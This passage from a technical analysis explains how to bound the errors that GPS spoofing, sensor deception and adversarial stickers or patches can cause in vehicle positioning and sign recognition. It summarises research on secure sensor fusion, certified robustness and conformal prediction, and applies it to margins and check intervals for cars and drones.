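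The receiver cannot reliably check the satellites against its own clock, because it continually uses the satellites to correct that clock. Baweja calculates that such a test might never detect a pull slower than about 11 nanoseconds per second, which would add up to 955 microseconds in a day. As with the ship's position in the last section, the undetected error has no limit unless something else ends the attack.

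Baweja therefore gives a bound that applies only after a separate check, which compares the satellites with each other, has detected the attack. The receiver then stops following the satellites and relies on its own oscillator:

time bound = smallest offset the check can detect + expected oscillator drift

The first term is about 111 nanoseconds, which is five times the normal disagreement between satellites. One second of oscillator drift adds about 3 nanoseconds, making the bound 114 nanoseconds. After 60 seconds the bound is 458 nanoseconds. This allows for only one standard deviation of drift, which a normally distributed error would exceed about a third of the time. Allowing for five standard deviations raises the 60-second bound to 1,844 nanoseconds.

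In the recording, the comparison between satellites raised an alarm about four minutes before the attacker had fully captured the receiver. By then the clock error was already between 310 and 3,700 nanoseconds, depending on how Baweja estimated the clock's normal drift. The bound does not cover this earlier error. The bound also depends on the satellite comparison working, and Baweja does not know how often it would miss an attacker who coordinated the false signals more closely. The data come from one receiver and one test campaign, and Baweja states no integrity risk for the bound. He calls it a calibrated engineering bound, not a certified one.

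## Bounding the error when only some sensors can be deceived

In the airliner example, the assessor assumed that the inertial sensors were not deceived. Sometimes an assessor cannot identify in advance any sensor that will be free from deception, but can put an upper limit on how many an adversary could deceive at once. If that limit ensures that most of the sensors are not deceived, it can be enough to bound the error, whatever values the deceived sensors report.

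### Combining intervals when one may be false

Suppose each sensor reports an interval, and an honest sensor's interval always contains the true value. The computer scientist Keith Marzullo devised a way to combine n intervals when at most f of them are false. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) describes the result as the smallest interval that contains every point where n − f of the intervals overlap. The true value must lie inside it, because at least n − f sensors are honest and all their intervals contain that value.

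For example, three sensors measure a ship's distance along a channel in metres, and at most one is false. Two honest sensors report 98 to 102 and 99 to 103, and a false one reports 102 to 106. Here n − f is 2, so the method keeps the points that at least two intervals cover. The honest intervals overlap from 99 to 102, and the second honest interval overlaps the false one from 102 to 103. The result, 99 to 103, still contains the true distance, but it is a metre wider than the honest overlap, which the crew would use if they knew which sensor was false.

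The attacker can do little more than this. A false interval of 110 to 114 would overlap neither honest interval and have no effect. A false interval of 90 to 110, imitating a very imprecise sensor, would stretch the result to 98 to 103, the full range that the two honest intervals together cover.

| Share of sensors that are false | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | The result contains the true value and is no wider than the widest honest interval |
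| A third or more, but less than half | The result contains the true value, and no point in it is further from the truth than the width of the widest honest interval |
| Half or more | No limit on the error |

When fewer than half of the sensors can be deceived, the guarantee holds because any n − f intervals include at least one honest one. When fewer than a third can be deceived, both ends of the result must lie in the same honest interval, because there are too few honest intervals for the two ends to lie in entirely different ones. If a fourth, honest sensor reports 97 to 101, the method requires three intervals to overlap. With the false report of 90 to 110, the result is then 98 to 102, as narrow as a single honest interval.

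The Brooks-Iyengar algorithm, a related method, instead picks the point that the most intervals cover. According to *Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion* (2026), it tolerates false sensors only if they make up less than a third of the total. In the three-sensor example, the only point in all three intervals is 102, so the algorithm would report the attacker's choice of 102 even if the ship were at 99.

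If more sensors are deceived than the assessor allowed for, the method can fail completely. For example, if two of the three sensors are deceived and both report 110 to 114, the result is 110 to 114, and the accurate sensor looks like the deceived one.

Ordinary noise can also break the guarantee. If the intervals extend three standard deviations each way, then with two unattacked sensors, at least one interval will miss the true value in 0.54% of readings. Reducing this to 2 in 10 million requires intervals that extend about 5.3 standard deviations each way, which is almost 80% wider. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a method that does not need a known noise limit. It compares the sensors within every group of N − q, where N is the number of sensors and q is the number that may be giving false data. Like the interval method, it requires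 that fewer than half of the sensors give false data.

### How many false sensors an estimator can correct

Interval fusion needs several sensors that measure the same quantity. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider sensors that measure different quantities in a system that changes according to known linear equations. They allow the false data to take any value, but they assume no noise and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout.

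A system is observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to work out its state. Fawzi and colleagues prove that an estimator can recover the exact state when any q sensors give false readings if and only if any two different states produce different readings over time on more than 2q sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states the same condition as a requirement that the system remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

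The factor of two comes from ambiguity, as in Pasqualetti and colleagues' analysis. Suppose four sensors measure a ship's position and up to two may be false. If two read 0 metres and two read 50, the ship could be at either position, because each explanation requires two false sensors. A fifth sensor would resolve the ambiguity. Detecting false data without identifying which sensors are false only requires the system to remain observable after the removal of any q sensors, because one accurate sensor that disagrees with the others is enough to reveal the deception.

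Satellite navigation shows the same pattern. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position because it has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. It needs at least five to detect one faulty satellite and six to isolate it (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2024, *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information*). In general, detecting q faults takes 4 + q satellites and isolating them takes 4 + 2q. By this count, a receiver with 12 satellites in view could correct up to four false ones, but if a spoofer falsifies all 12, the receiver has no true signal to check them against.

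A better controller cannot avoid the limit. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a controller can stabilise the system using the attacked readings, an estimator can also recover the state from them. The result is weaker when the readings are noisy, because an attacker can hide a small error in the noise and the estimator can then recover the state only approximately.

The obvious way to find the false sensors is to try every combination. With five position sources and two false ones, there are only 10 combinations, which a vehicle's computer can check easily. With 50 sensors and 10 false ones, as might happen in a power grid, there are about 10 billion. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) notes that even calculating how many false sensors a system can tolerate is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster estimator based on compressed sensing, a technique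 for recovering data in which most entries are zero. The 2q condition guarantees that some estimator can correct the errors, but it doesn't guarantee that this faster one always will.

Assuming that the attacker keeps the same sensors is reasonable when taking control of one is slow compared with the period the estimator uses. But if a car drives through a lidar attack and then a GPS attack within that period, both sensors count toward q.

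### Sensors that share an input

Suppose a ship has two GPS receivers, a radar that measures distances to charted landmarks, and a speed log. The speed log can't help correct a constant position error, because it reads the same whether the ship is on its track or 50 metres to one side. The other three sensors measure position, and three are enough to correct one false reading. But as in the earlier example of common-mode failure, one false signal deceives both GPS receivers. Then q is 2, and the ship needs five position sensors. With only three, the two false positions outvote the radar.

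An assessor should therefore count independent sources instead of instruments. The two GPS receivers count as one source, and the ship needs a third source besides GPS and radar to identify which of those two is false.

Some shared inputs are less obvious:

- **Signal.** Zhang and colleagues list an attack in which false satellite navigation distorts the lidar image, so an attack on GPS can make the lidar wrong too.
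- **Map.** If a lidar and a camera both find their position on the same map, and the map is half a metre out, they will agree on the wrong position.
- **Clock.** At 25 metres per second, a shared clock that is 20 milliseconds out shifts positions by half a metre along the road. The 1-millisecond error in Baweja's recording would shift them by only 2.5 centimetres.
- **Calibration.** As on the airliner, false GPS readings can corrupt the calibration of the inertial sensors.

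### How false GPS took over a car's position estimate

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested whether combining GPS with other sensors defeats spoofing in self-driving cars, as many engineers expected. It examined the positioning software in Baidu's Apollo, which uses a Kalman filter to combine GPS with inertial sensors and a lidar that locates the car by matching its surroundings to a map. The filter receives a GPS position once a second and a lidar position five times a second, and tests each one before using it.

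Combining the sensors usually kept the error small. In a simulated drive without noise, the most harmful false data the researchers found shifted the estimate by only 7.6 centimetres, because the lidar kept correcting it. On a four-minute recording from a real drive, 71% of the ten-second attacks caused errors of less than 50 centimetres. But 14% caused errors of more than 2 metres, and in all of these the error grew exponentially.

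These attacks succeeded mainly when the filter's estimate was uncertain or the lidar gave an imprecise position. The filter then gave more weight to GPS, so the false data moved the estimate further. Once the estimate was wrong enough, the filter rejected genuine lidar positions because they differed too much from it. For instance, if that difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, a common threshold rejects lidar positions more than about 0.4 metres from the estimate. With the lidar excluded, GPS determined the estimated position.

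In the threat model, an attacker follows the car, tracks its position and can falsify its GPS for two minutes. On each of six recordings, the attack produced an error large enough to take the car off the road at least 97% of the time, and onto the wrong side at least 91% of the time. The attack took about half a minute on average. The researchers chose the best attack settings for each recording in hindsight. With settings chosen from other recordings, the success rates fell to 84% and 81%.

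On one recording, random false positions produced an off-road error only 3.7% of the time, compared with 98% for the designed attack. Testing with random positions alone would have greatly understated the risk.

The attacker did not need to track the car precisely. With typical position errors of 17 centimetres, the attack reached the off-road distance 84% of the time. On the simulated airliner, however, errors of 4 millimetres were enough to expose the attack. One likely reason is that the airliner's detector added up thousands of residuals, while Apollo's filter tested each reading separately.

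The extra sensors did not protect the car because only GPS and lidar measured its position directly. When one of two sources is false, an estimator can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which source is wrong. The filter resolved the disagreement based on how precise each source appeared to be, and the false GPS positions appeared as precise as normal ones.

Shen and colleagues used recordings and a simulator, and did not spoof a real car. In the simulator, the complete Apollo system drove into a road barrier or a traffic sign. They had access to only one production-grade positioning system, Apollo's, so the success rates may not apply to other manufacturers' software or to later versions. Two filters designed for general robotics also failed, but they were so inaccurate that even random false positions usually defeated them.

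### A camera as the third source

A camera that detects lane markings can measure a car's sideways position without GPS, lidar or a map. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares this measurement with the fused position, using a cumulative detector. On four recordings, the detector caught every attack of the 2020 kind with no false alarms, and the average sideways error at detection was below half a metre. On a night drive, it caught all 98 simulated attacks at an average error of 0.29 metres. Those 98 attacks all used the same pattern of false data, so they are weak evidence of how well the detector would catch other patterns.

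An attacker who knows the detector can cause a sideways error of 0.7 metres without triggering an alarm, which is about enough to touch the lane line. An attacker who could also predict the camera's errors might reach 0.99 metres by exploiting an average error, or 1.29 metres by waiting for a rare large one. The researchers conclude that the defence works because these figures are below 1.3 metres, which they take as the attacker's goal on a local road. However, the 2020 study put the distance needed to leave a local road at 0.895 metres, which an attacker who could predict the camera's errors might exceed.

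Detection alone was also not enough. On one highway recording, when the car braked after the alarm but still steered by the fused position, the error reached the attacker's goal in more than 75% of cases. When the car steered mainly by the camera after the alarm, it stopped within its lane. A test with a full-size vehicle in a parking lot gave similar results at speeds of up to 4 metres per second. But the researchers put the false positions directly into the software and took the lane lines from a map, so this test did not show how well a camera would track the lane.

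The lane check cannot measure errors along the road, and it needs visible markings. In the recorded attacks, only 15 of 1,813 starting points led to the attacker's goal on a stretch without markings. The researchers argue that attackers cannot choose where the filter becomes vulnerable. They also exclude an attacker who deceives the camera and the positioning system together.

That exclusion matters because attackers can deceive the other sources too. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used a roadside laser to shift a moving vehicle's lidar-based position estimate by more than 4.2 metres with each of three common positioning methods. The vehicle used only lidar, so the experiment does not show what would happen with GPS or inertial sensors as well. The attack worked best in open areas, where the few objects the lidar could use to fix the vehicle's position lay in one direction.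 Among buildings, the lidar could still use objects outside the laser's reach.

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites Ghost Navigator, another attack on fused positioning. The paper proposes checking whether the manoeuvre implied by GPS matches what the car's cameras and other sensors record. This check could expose a turn that never happened, but probably not a slow drift within a lane.

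### Choosing an honest reference

| Reference | Time to detect false GPS | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | About 5 to 12 seconds in tests with car and phone data | Slow drift, or false data during calibration |
| Carrier phase with inertial sensors | Within 2 seconds on recorded drives | A transmitter that moves with the vehicle |
| Cellular and Wi-Fi positions | Depends on updates, every 3 to 10 seconds on phones | Small errors, areas with poor coverage, false base stations |
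| Authenticated Galileo messages | About 30 seconds by design, not a measured result | Genuine signals that an attacker rebroadcasts |

*GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) reports that, for cars and phones, methods using inertial sensors without network positions took about 5 to 12 seconds to detect spoofing. Inertial sensors helped most when the false position moved away quickly, and much less when it drifted slowly.

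The delays also depend on accepting many false alarms, at a rate of 5% to 15% per position in these tests. With one position a second, that means a false alarm every 7 to 20 seconds on average, which is far too often for a car that stops at each alarm.

Carrier-phase checks measure movement more precisely. A receiver that tracks the phase of the main civilian GPS signal, which has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres, can measure changes in position to less than a centimetre. This makes it easier to detect a false signal that doesn't reflect the vehicle's movement over bumps in the road. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* reports detecting simulated worst-case attacks, added to recordings of real drives, within two seconds. A transmitter attached to the vehicle would be harder to detect because it would move over the same bumps.

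Cellular and Wi-Fi signals can provide an independent position that does not drift. Liu and Papadimitratos tested this with simulated network data for a self-driving car, and with phones exposed to false signals in a Norwegian village. Using network positions without inertial sensors, they detected 81% to 96% of the false positions in the simulated data but only 36% to 54% in the village, where network positions were sparse. They counted a position as false only if it was more than 10 metres out, so the results are little evidence of whether the method would detect a car being pushed 2 metres into the next lane.

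The 2025 tests also assumed that the networks were trustworthy. In their 2024 paper, Liu and Papadimitratos point out that attackers can replay network signals or set up false base stations. They propose calculating positions from many different groups of satellites, base stations and Wi-Fi access points, and comparing the results. The method can detect an attack if enough of the groups contain only genuine signals, so it still depends on the number of false sources being limited.

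Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast codes that let a receiver check whether a navigation message is genuine. The key for checking a code follows about 30 seconds later, roughly the length of the average takeover of Apollo's position estimate. The codes protect the content of the message, but not the arrival time from which the receiver calculates its position. If an attacker rebroadcasts a genuine signal one microsecond late, the satellite appears 300 metres further away, and the message still passes the check. Liu and Papadimitratos add that some attacks can make a signal appear to arrive early.

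An uncompromised reference must also be precise enough. Suppose a car's lidar is accurate to 0.3 metres, its cellular position is accurate to 30 metres, and its GPS position is false. With at most one false source among the three, interval fusion still gives a valid bound. But an attacker who places the GPS position 20 metres to the side stretches the fused interval by 20 metres, because the false position still overlaps the wide cellular interval. If a camera accurate to 0.6 metres replaced the cellular source, the fused interval would be at most 1.8 metres wide, with every point within 1.2 metres of the true position. To guarantee that the error stays within the alert limit whichever point in the interval the car uses, the third source, used alongside lidar and GPS, has to be accurate to half that limit.

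## Bounding the risk when a neural network interprets the sensors

The earlier limits on undetected error rely on a filter that moves its estimate by a known fraction of each residual. A neural network that labels camera images has no such fraction. Often there is no residual either, because a car cannot predict what the next road sign will show. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an attacker can usually make the network give a wrong label by changing the image too slightly for a person to see.

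An engineer could try to replace the filter's gain with the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. But if a network has 50 layers and each can at most double a change, multiplying the layers' limits gives 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, even if no real image comes close to that. Following the range of possible values through each layer gives a tighter limit but takes far more computing. Tests of this approach still tend to use small images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, uses three collections of images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

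Such methods are meant to produce a certificate, which is a proof that an output stays correct for every input change within a stated set.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate without analysing the network's layers. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and reports the label the network gives most often. Cohen and colleagues proved how much an attacker would have to change the image to alter the result.

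The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all its colour values. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, and the network classifies 99% of the noisy copies as a stop sign. When an attacker alters the image, the noisy copies scatter around the altered image. In the worst case, all the images that the network misclassifies lie in the direction of the attacker's change, beyond a flat boundary. Noise in any one direction is normally distributed, so 1% of the copies lie more than 2.33 standard deviations from the original in that direction. The boundary is therefore 2.33 × 0.5, or about 1.16, from the original image. As long as the attacker's change is shorter than that, the network will still classify more than half of the noisy copies as a stop sign.

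In general, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability of the most common label, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. If the assessor also knows an upper limit q on the probability of every other label, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot support a larger radius.

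The proof holds for any network, but the engineer has to estimate p. To do this, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph from ImageNet, a standard test set. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, with at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. An engineer would therefore certify test images in advance, not while the vehicle is driving. Labelling an image with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1%. An attacker can prevent an answer with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, so the assessor also has to consider what the vehicle does without one.

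Noise also makes images harder to recognise. In these 2019 tests, the system certified 37% of the photographs at a radius of 1.0 and labelled 57% correctly without an attack.

### Why a sticker falls outside the radius

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over all of them, each value changes by 1.16 / √150,528, or 0.003, which is about 0.76 grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the attacker confines the change to a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, each of the 1,200 values there can change by 0.034, or about nine grey levels, which is enough to tint the patch faintly but too little to imitate a sticker.

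Turning one white pixel black changes three values by 1 each. This change has a length of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the certified radius. Turning the whole patch from white to black produces a change of length 34.6, about 30 times the radius.

Adding more noise would not solve the problem. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius the method can certify is about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise, even if the network gives every copy the same label. Certifying a radius of 34.6 would require noise with a standard deviation about nine times the whole range from black to white, which would make any sign unrecognisable. The certificate is useful against an attacker who slightly alters the camera data electronically, whereas a sticker can completely change the few pixels it affects.

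### Certificates for patches

A patch certificate holds whatever the attacker puts inside the patch, provided the patch stays within a set size. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing method, PatchCleanser, to images of German traffic signs. The images were 128 by 128 pixels, and the patch was 20 by 20, or 2.4% of the image. The method blanks out parts of the image with 36 overlapping masks, each 38 by 38 pixels, so that at least one mask hides the patch completely wherever it is.

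The system first labels the image under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, it reports that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and pairs it with each other mask in turn. If the label stays the same in every pairing, the system reports that label. If no mask passes this test, the system reports the majority label.

To certify a test image, an engineer checks that the network labels the clean image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. Passing this check guarantees the right label when a patch is present. When a mask hides the patch, the image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the network labels it correctly whichever second mask the system adds. A unanimous label in the first round must therefore be correct. If the majority label is wrong, the network gives a different label under the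 mask that hides the patch, and that label passes the second test. A wrong label cannot pass, because it changes to the correct one when the system adds the mask that hides the patch.

With an ordinarily trained network, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of 2,000 test images. One mask can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80. After they trained the network on images with pairs of masks, the certified share rose to 60.0%. When the digits are hidden, the network has to rely on whatever is still visible, which may be less reliable on other roads or with other cameras.

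The retrained system also labelled 85.7% of images correctly when the researchers added patches. But they had designed those patches against the network without the masks, and a patch designed against the whole defence might cause more errors. For these images, the accuracy against the worst patch of that size is therefore between 60.0% and 85.7%. All the patches were digital, so the test did not cover the effects of printing, lighting or a moving camera.

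*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for PatchCleanser on ImageNet. The table shows those for PatchCleanser's most accurate network alongside the traffic-sign results.

| Images | Patch size | Correct without an attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary training | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| Traffic signs, training with masks | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
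| ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

Lyu and colleagues report a higher figure, 75.5% for a 2% patch, for their method, which uses one round of masks. They prove that at least six masks hide any patch, but not that the final vote is correct. The system reports a label that appears exactly six times or, if there is none, the majority label. If seven masked copies gave the right label and all the others gave the same wrong one, the system would report the wrong label. The PatchCleanser figures are therefore safer to use in a risk assessment.

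Masking also takes time. If the network needs one millisecond per masked copy, PatchCleanser takes 36 milliseconds when the first labels agree and up to two-thirds of a second when they disagree. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in two-thirds of a second. A patch that affects only some of the masked copies makes the labels disagree, so the system may be slowest when it is under attack.

An assessor can certify more scenes by accepting a weaker guarantee, that any patch which changes the label will trigger a warning. The warning helps only if the vehicle can respond to it safely. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested this guarantee on three image collections, including ImageNet and traffic signs. At one setting, the share of images certified was only 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below the accuracy without an attack.

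### Object detectors, lidar and steering commands

A driving system needs more than one label per image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends patch certificates to networks that list every kind of object in an image. It guarantees minimum values for precision (the share of listed objects that are really there) and recall (the share of real objects that are listed). But the list does not include locations, so it does not show whether a pedestrian is on the pavement or in front of the car.

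For an object detector, a certificate would have to guarantee that the detector places each real object roughly correctly and reports no false object in the vehicle's path. For lidar, the stated set would have to include points that an attacker adds, removes or moves. A limit on changes in colour values covers none of these. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe systems that control the vehicle's movements from camera images without separate steps for perception and planning. Such a system may have no label to certify, so the certificate would have to bound how far the steering or braking command could change.

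### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, along with how often such a set will contain the true label. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) describe the standard method in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*. An engineer sets aside some images with known labels for calibration and gives each a score. One common score is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the true label, so a higher score means a worse prediction.

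Suppose there are 99 calibration images and the engineer wants the set to contain the true label 90% of the time. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, say 0.85. For a new image, the set then includes every label the network gives a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives 70% to "stop", 20% to "give way" and 10% to "speed limit", the set contains "stop" and "give way". The planner can choose an action that is safe for both.

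This works because a new image from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so its true label has a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the 90th calibration score. A less accurate network still meets the target but produces larger sets. For a miss rate as low as 1 in a million, the engineer needs at least 999,999 calibration images, because with fewer the method has to include every label.

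An attack breaks the condition that the new image resembles the calibration images. If an attacker reduces the probability of "stop" to 5%, the label's score rises to 0.95 and the set no longer includes it. If the attacker can do this to every stop sign, the sets for those signs will never contain the correct label, instead of containing it 90% of the time as intended. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites experiments in which standard attacks on neural networks also defeated conformal prediction.

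### Larger sets to allow for an attack

Gendler and colleagues combined conformal prediction with randomised smoothing, in a method that Yan and colleagues explain. They average each score over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, to the average. An attack of length ε can raise the resulting score by at most ε/σ. The engineer raises the threshold by the same amount, so if the true label would have been in the prediction set without the attack, it stays there.

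For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the attack has length 0.25, the threshold of 0.85 converts to 1.04, rises by 0.5 to 1.54, and converts back to about 0.94. A label now needs an average probability of only about 6% to enter the set, so "speed limit" joins the other two. For an attack of length 1, a label would need only about 0.12%.

Yan and colleagues found that this guarantee fails in practice because it assumes exact averages, while a computer can only estimate them from a limited number of noisy copies. They corrected it by adding an allowance for the sampling error to both the calibration scores and the new score:

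allowance = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

N is the number of noisy copies, and β is the accepted chance that the error exceeds the allowance. The table continues the example with an attack of length 0.25 and β = 0.001.

| What the threshold allows for | Lowest probability at which a label enters the set |
|---|---|
| No attack | 15% |
| Attack, with exact averages | 6.2% |
| Attack and sampling error, 10,000 copies | 3.4% |
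| Attack and sampling error, 256 copies | 0%, so the set contains every label |

A set with every label always contains the truth but is useless to a planner. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) also reports that the corrected method often produces such sets, and replaces the noise with a program that calculates limits on the network's output. Yan and colleagues changed the scores and the training, which made the sets up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet. A reduction of that size would shrink a set of all 1,000 ImageNet labels to about 59.

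Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation required. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) needs only one yes-or-no certificate, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy of the input. The one-copy method guarantees coverage on average but does not guarantee that every label in the original set stays in it. Its noise must stay unpredictable, because an attacker who knew it in advance could break the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates that take less computation, with guarantees that hold on average.

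Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, calibrate with images they have attacked themselves. When the attack strength used in calibration was suitable, coverage stayed close to the target over a range of later attacks. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) offers the option of keeping the ordinary prediction sets and calculating how far an attack of any given size could reduce their coverage. This may suit an assessor better, since a guaranteed coverage of 70% under attack is usable even if the original target was 90%.

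High average coverage can still hide poor coverage in some conditions. Suppose the sets contain the truth in 95% of daytime scenes but only 45% of night scenes, and a tenth of scenes are at night. The average is 90%, but an attacker who waits for night faces a system that misses the truth 55% of the time. The methods that rely on noise also assume a limit on the length of the attacker's change, so their guarantee doesn't cover a visible sticker.

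### From a certificate to a risk figure

For an attack within the certified set, the probability of harm is at most

share of scenes not certified × probability that a wrong label causes harm

Suppose a misread sign causes harm one time in ten, for example because another vehicle is crossing. If 60% of signs are certified, the risk of harm is at most 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%, per attacked sign. Some of the uncertified 40% may also be safe, but the assessor has no proof that they are.

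| Situation | Upper limit on harm per attacked sign |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 10% |
| 60% certified, attacker picks signs at random | 4% |
| 60% certified, attacker picks signs that are not certified | 10% |
| Sticker larger than the certificate allows | 10% |

In the earlier example, where one sign is attacked during 1 hour in every 10,000, a 4% limit reduces the total from 11 to 5 harmful events per million hours. But an attacker who has the same network could photograph local signs, run the certification check on them and choose one that fails. The reduction would then disappear. The operator of a shuttle on a fixed route could run the same check first and deal with the signs that fail.

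The certified set also has to match the physical threat. If a sign 70 centimetres across fills the image, a 2.4% patch corresponds to a square sticker about 11 centimetres wide. The certificate does not cover a 15-centimetre sticker, two small stickers far apart, or a light projected over the whole sign. Camera blur can also spread a sticker's colour beyond its edges, so the assessor should certify a patch somewhat larger than the sticker in the threat model. On ImageNet, increasing the patch from 1% to 3% of the image reduced the certified share from 66.4% to 59.0%.

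A vehicle usually sees a sign in many images, so the share of single images that are certified is not the share of approaches that are safe. For example, a car might need to read a sign correctly in four consecutive images. If 60% of images were certified, independently of one another, all four would be certified only 13% of the time. The figure is probably higher in practice. The assessor should run the check on recordings of whole approaches and count the approaches with enough certified images before the car has to brake. The recordings should cover the weather and lighting in which the vehicle will operate.

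### The objection that certificates cover the wrong threats

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. One of their objections is that an attacker's change doesn't have to be small by the certificate's measure of distance. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels a great deal, although a person would still recognise the sign. The sticker calculation supports this objection for randomised smoothing. Patch certificates partly address it, because they hold for any content inside the patch, but they still fail if the patch is larger than expected.

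Cullen and colleagues also point out that a certificate shows only that a label is stable, not that it is correct. A network that gave every image the same label would be certified on every image. Published certified accuracies count only correct labels, but a vehicle on the road has no correct labels to check against. If an attacker has already changed an image enough to make the network read "speed limit", the system may certify that false label.

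If the label on an already altered image has a certified radius of 1.16, and the attacker changed the image by less than that, the original image must have had the same label. The attack then did not cause any error in the label, although the network may have been wrong from the start. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem for stickers by measuring how often an image that already carries one receives both the right label and a proof.

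Cullen and colleagues consider two replies to their argument: that partial protection still improves security, and that certificates are still a research tool for specialists. They accept that partial protection has value, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to guide their search, and recommend giving access only to trusted users.

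The first reply is persuasive for a risk assessment if the assessor states which attacks the certificate covers and assumes that any others can succeed. A certificate for 11-centimetre stickers then removes only the attacks it covers from the calculation. The objection is much stronger when a manufacturer calls a whole vehicle certified because its sign reader passed a test on photographs.

### DARPA's programme on deception

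DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. DARPA gave the example of altered stop signs that a self-driving car's software read as 45 mph speed limit signs. GARD was meant to develop defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of why those defences worked.

DARPA's *GARD* page lists a virtual testbed, a software toolbox, a dataset of physical patches for testing object detectors, and practice material for people who build defences. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and the Pentagon requested no further money for 2025. These tools make it easier to compare defences, but neither source gives a guaranteed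 level of performance for any military vehicle.

According to DARPA's *SABER* page, which describes a later programme, the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulations or under controlled physical conditions. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on these risks has been "overly focused on the model" and should include the sensors, data links and surroundings. The programme plans for a team of testers to attack complete ground vehicles, and then drones, in operational exercises.

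## Setting margins, checks and fallbacks from the bound

An operator can use a limit on undetected error to set rules for the vehicle, such as how much room to leave, how often to check its position against a trusted source, and what to do when an alarm sounds.

### How often to check the position

Suppose a delivery drone flies along a corridor with 50 metres clear on each side. It takes a GPS position once a second and has the gain and threshold from the earlier filter example, so an attacker can add 1.5 metres of bias per step without an alarm. Random disturbances add an error with a standard deviation of 0.5√n metres after n steps. Allowing for three standard deviations, the drone stays inside the corridor as long as

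1.5n + 3 × 0.5√n ≤ 50

After 28 steps the left side is 49.9 metres, and after 29 it is 51.6. The drone therefore needs an exact position at least every 28 seconds from a source the attacker cannot reach, such as a surveyed ground marker that its camera recognises. If there were only random error, a check every 1,111 seconds would be enough.

The same formula gives the margin if the interval is fixed. With a marker every 60 seconds, the corridor would have to extend 102 metres to each side.

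Several details shorten the interval:

- At the 28th step, the drone still has about a 1 in 800 chance of being outside the corridor under the worst attack. Reducing this to 2 in 10 million costs only four steps.
- If the marker position can be wrong by up to 5 metres, the limit is 25 steps.
- The filter has to restart from the marker position. If it blends the marker in with a gain of 0.5, half of the attacker's 42 metres will remain.

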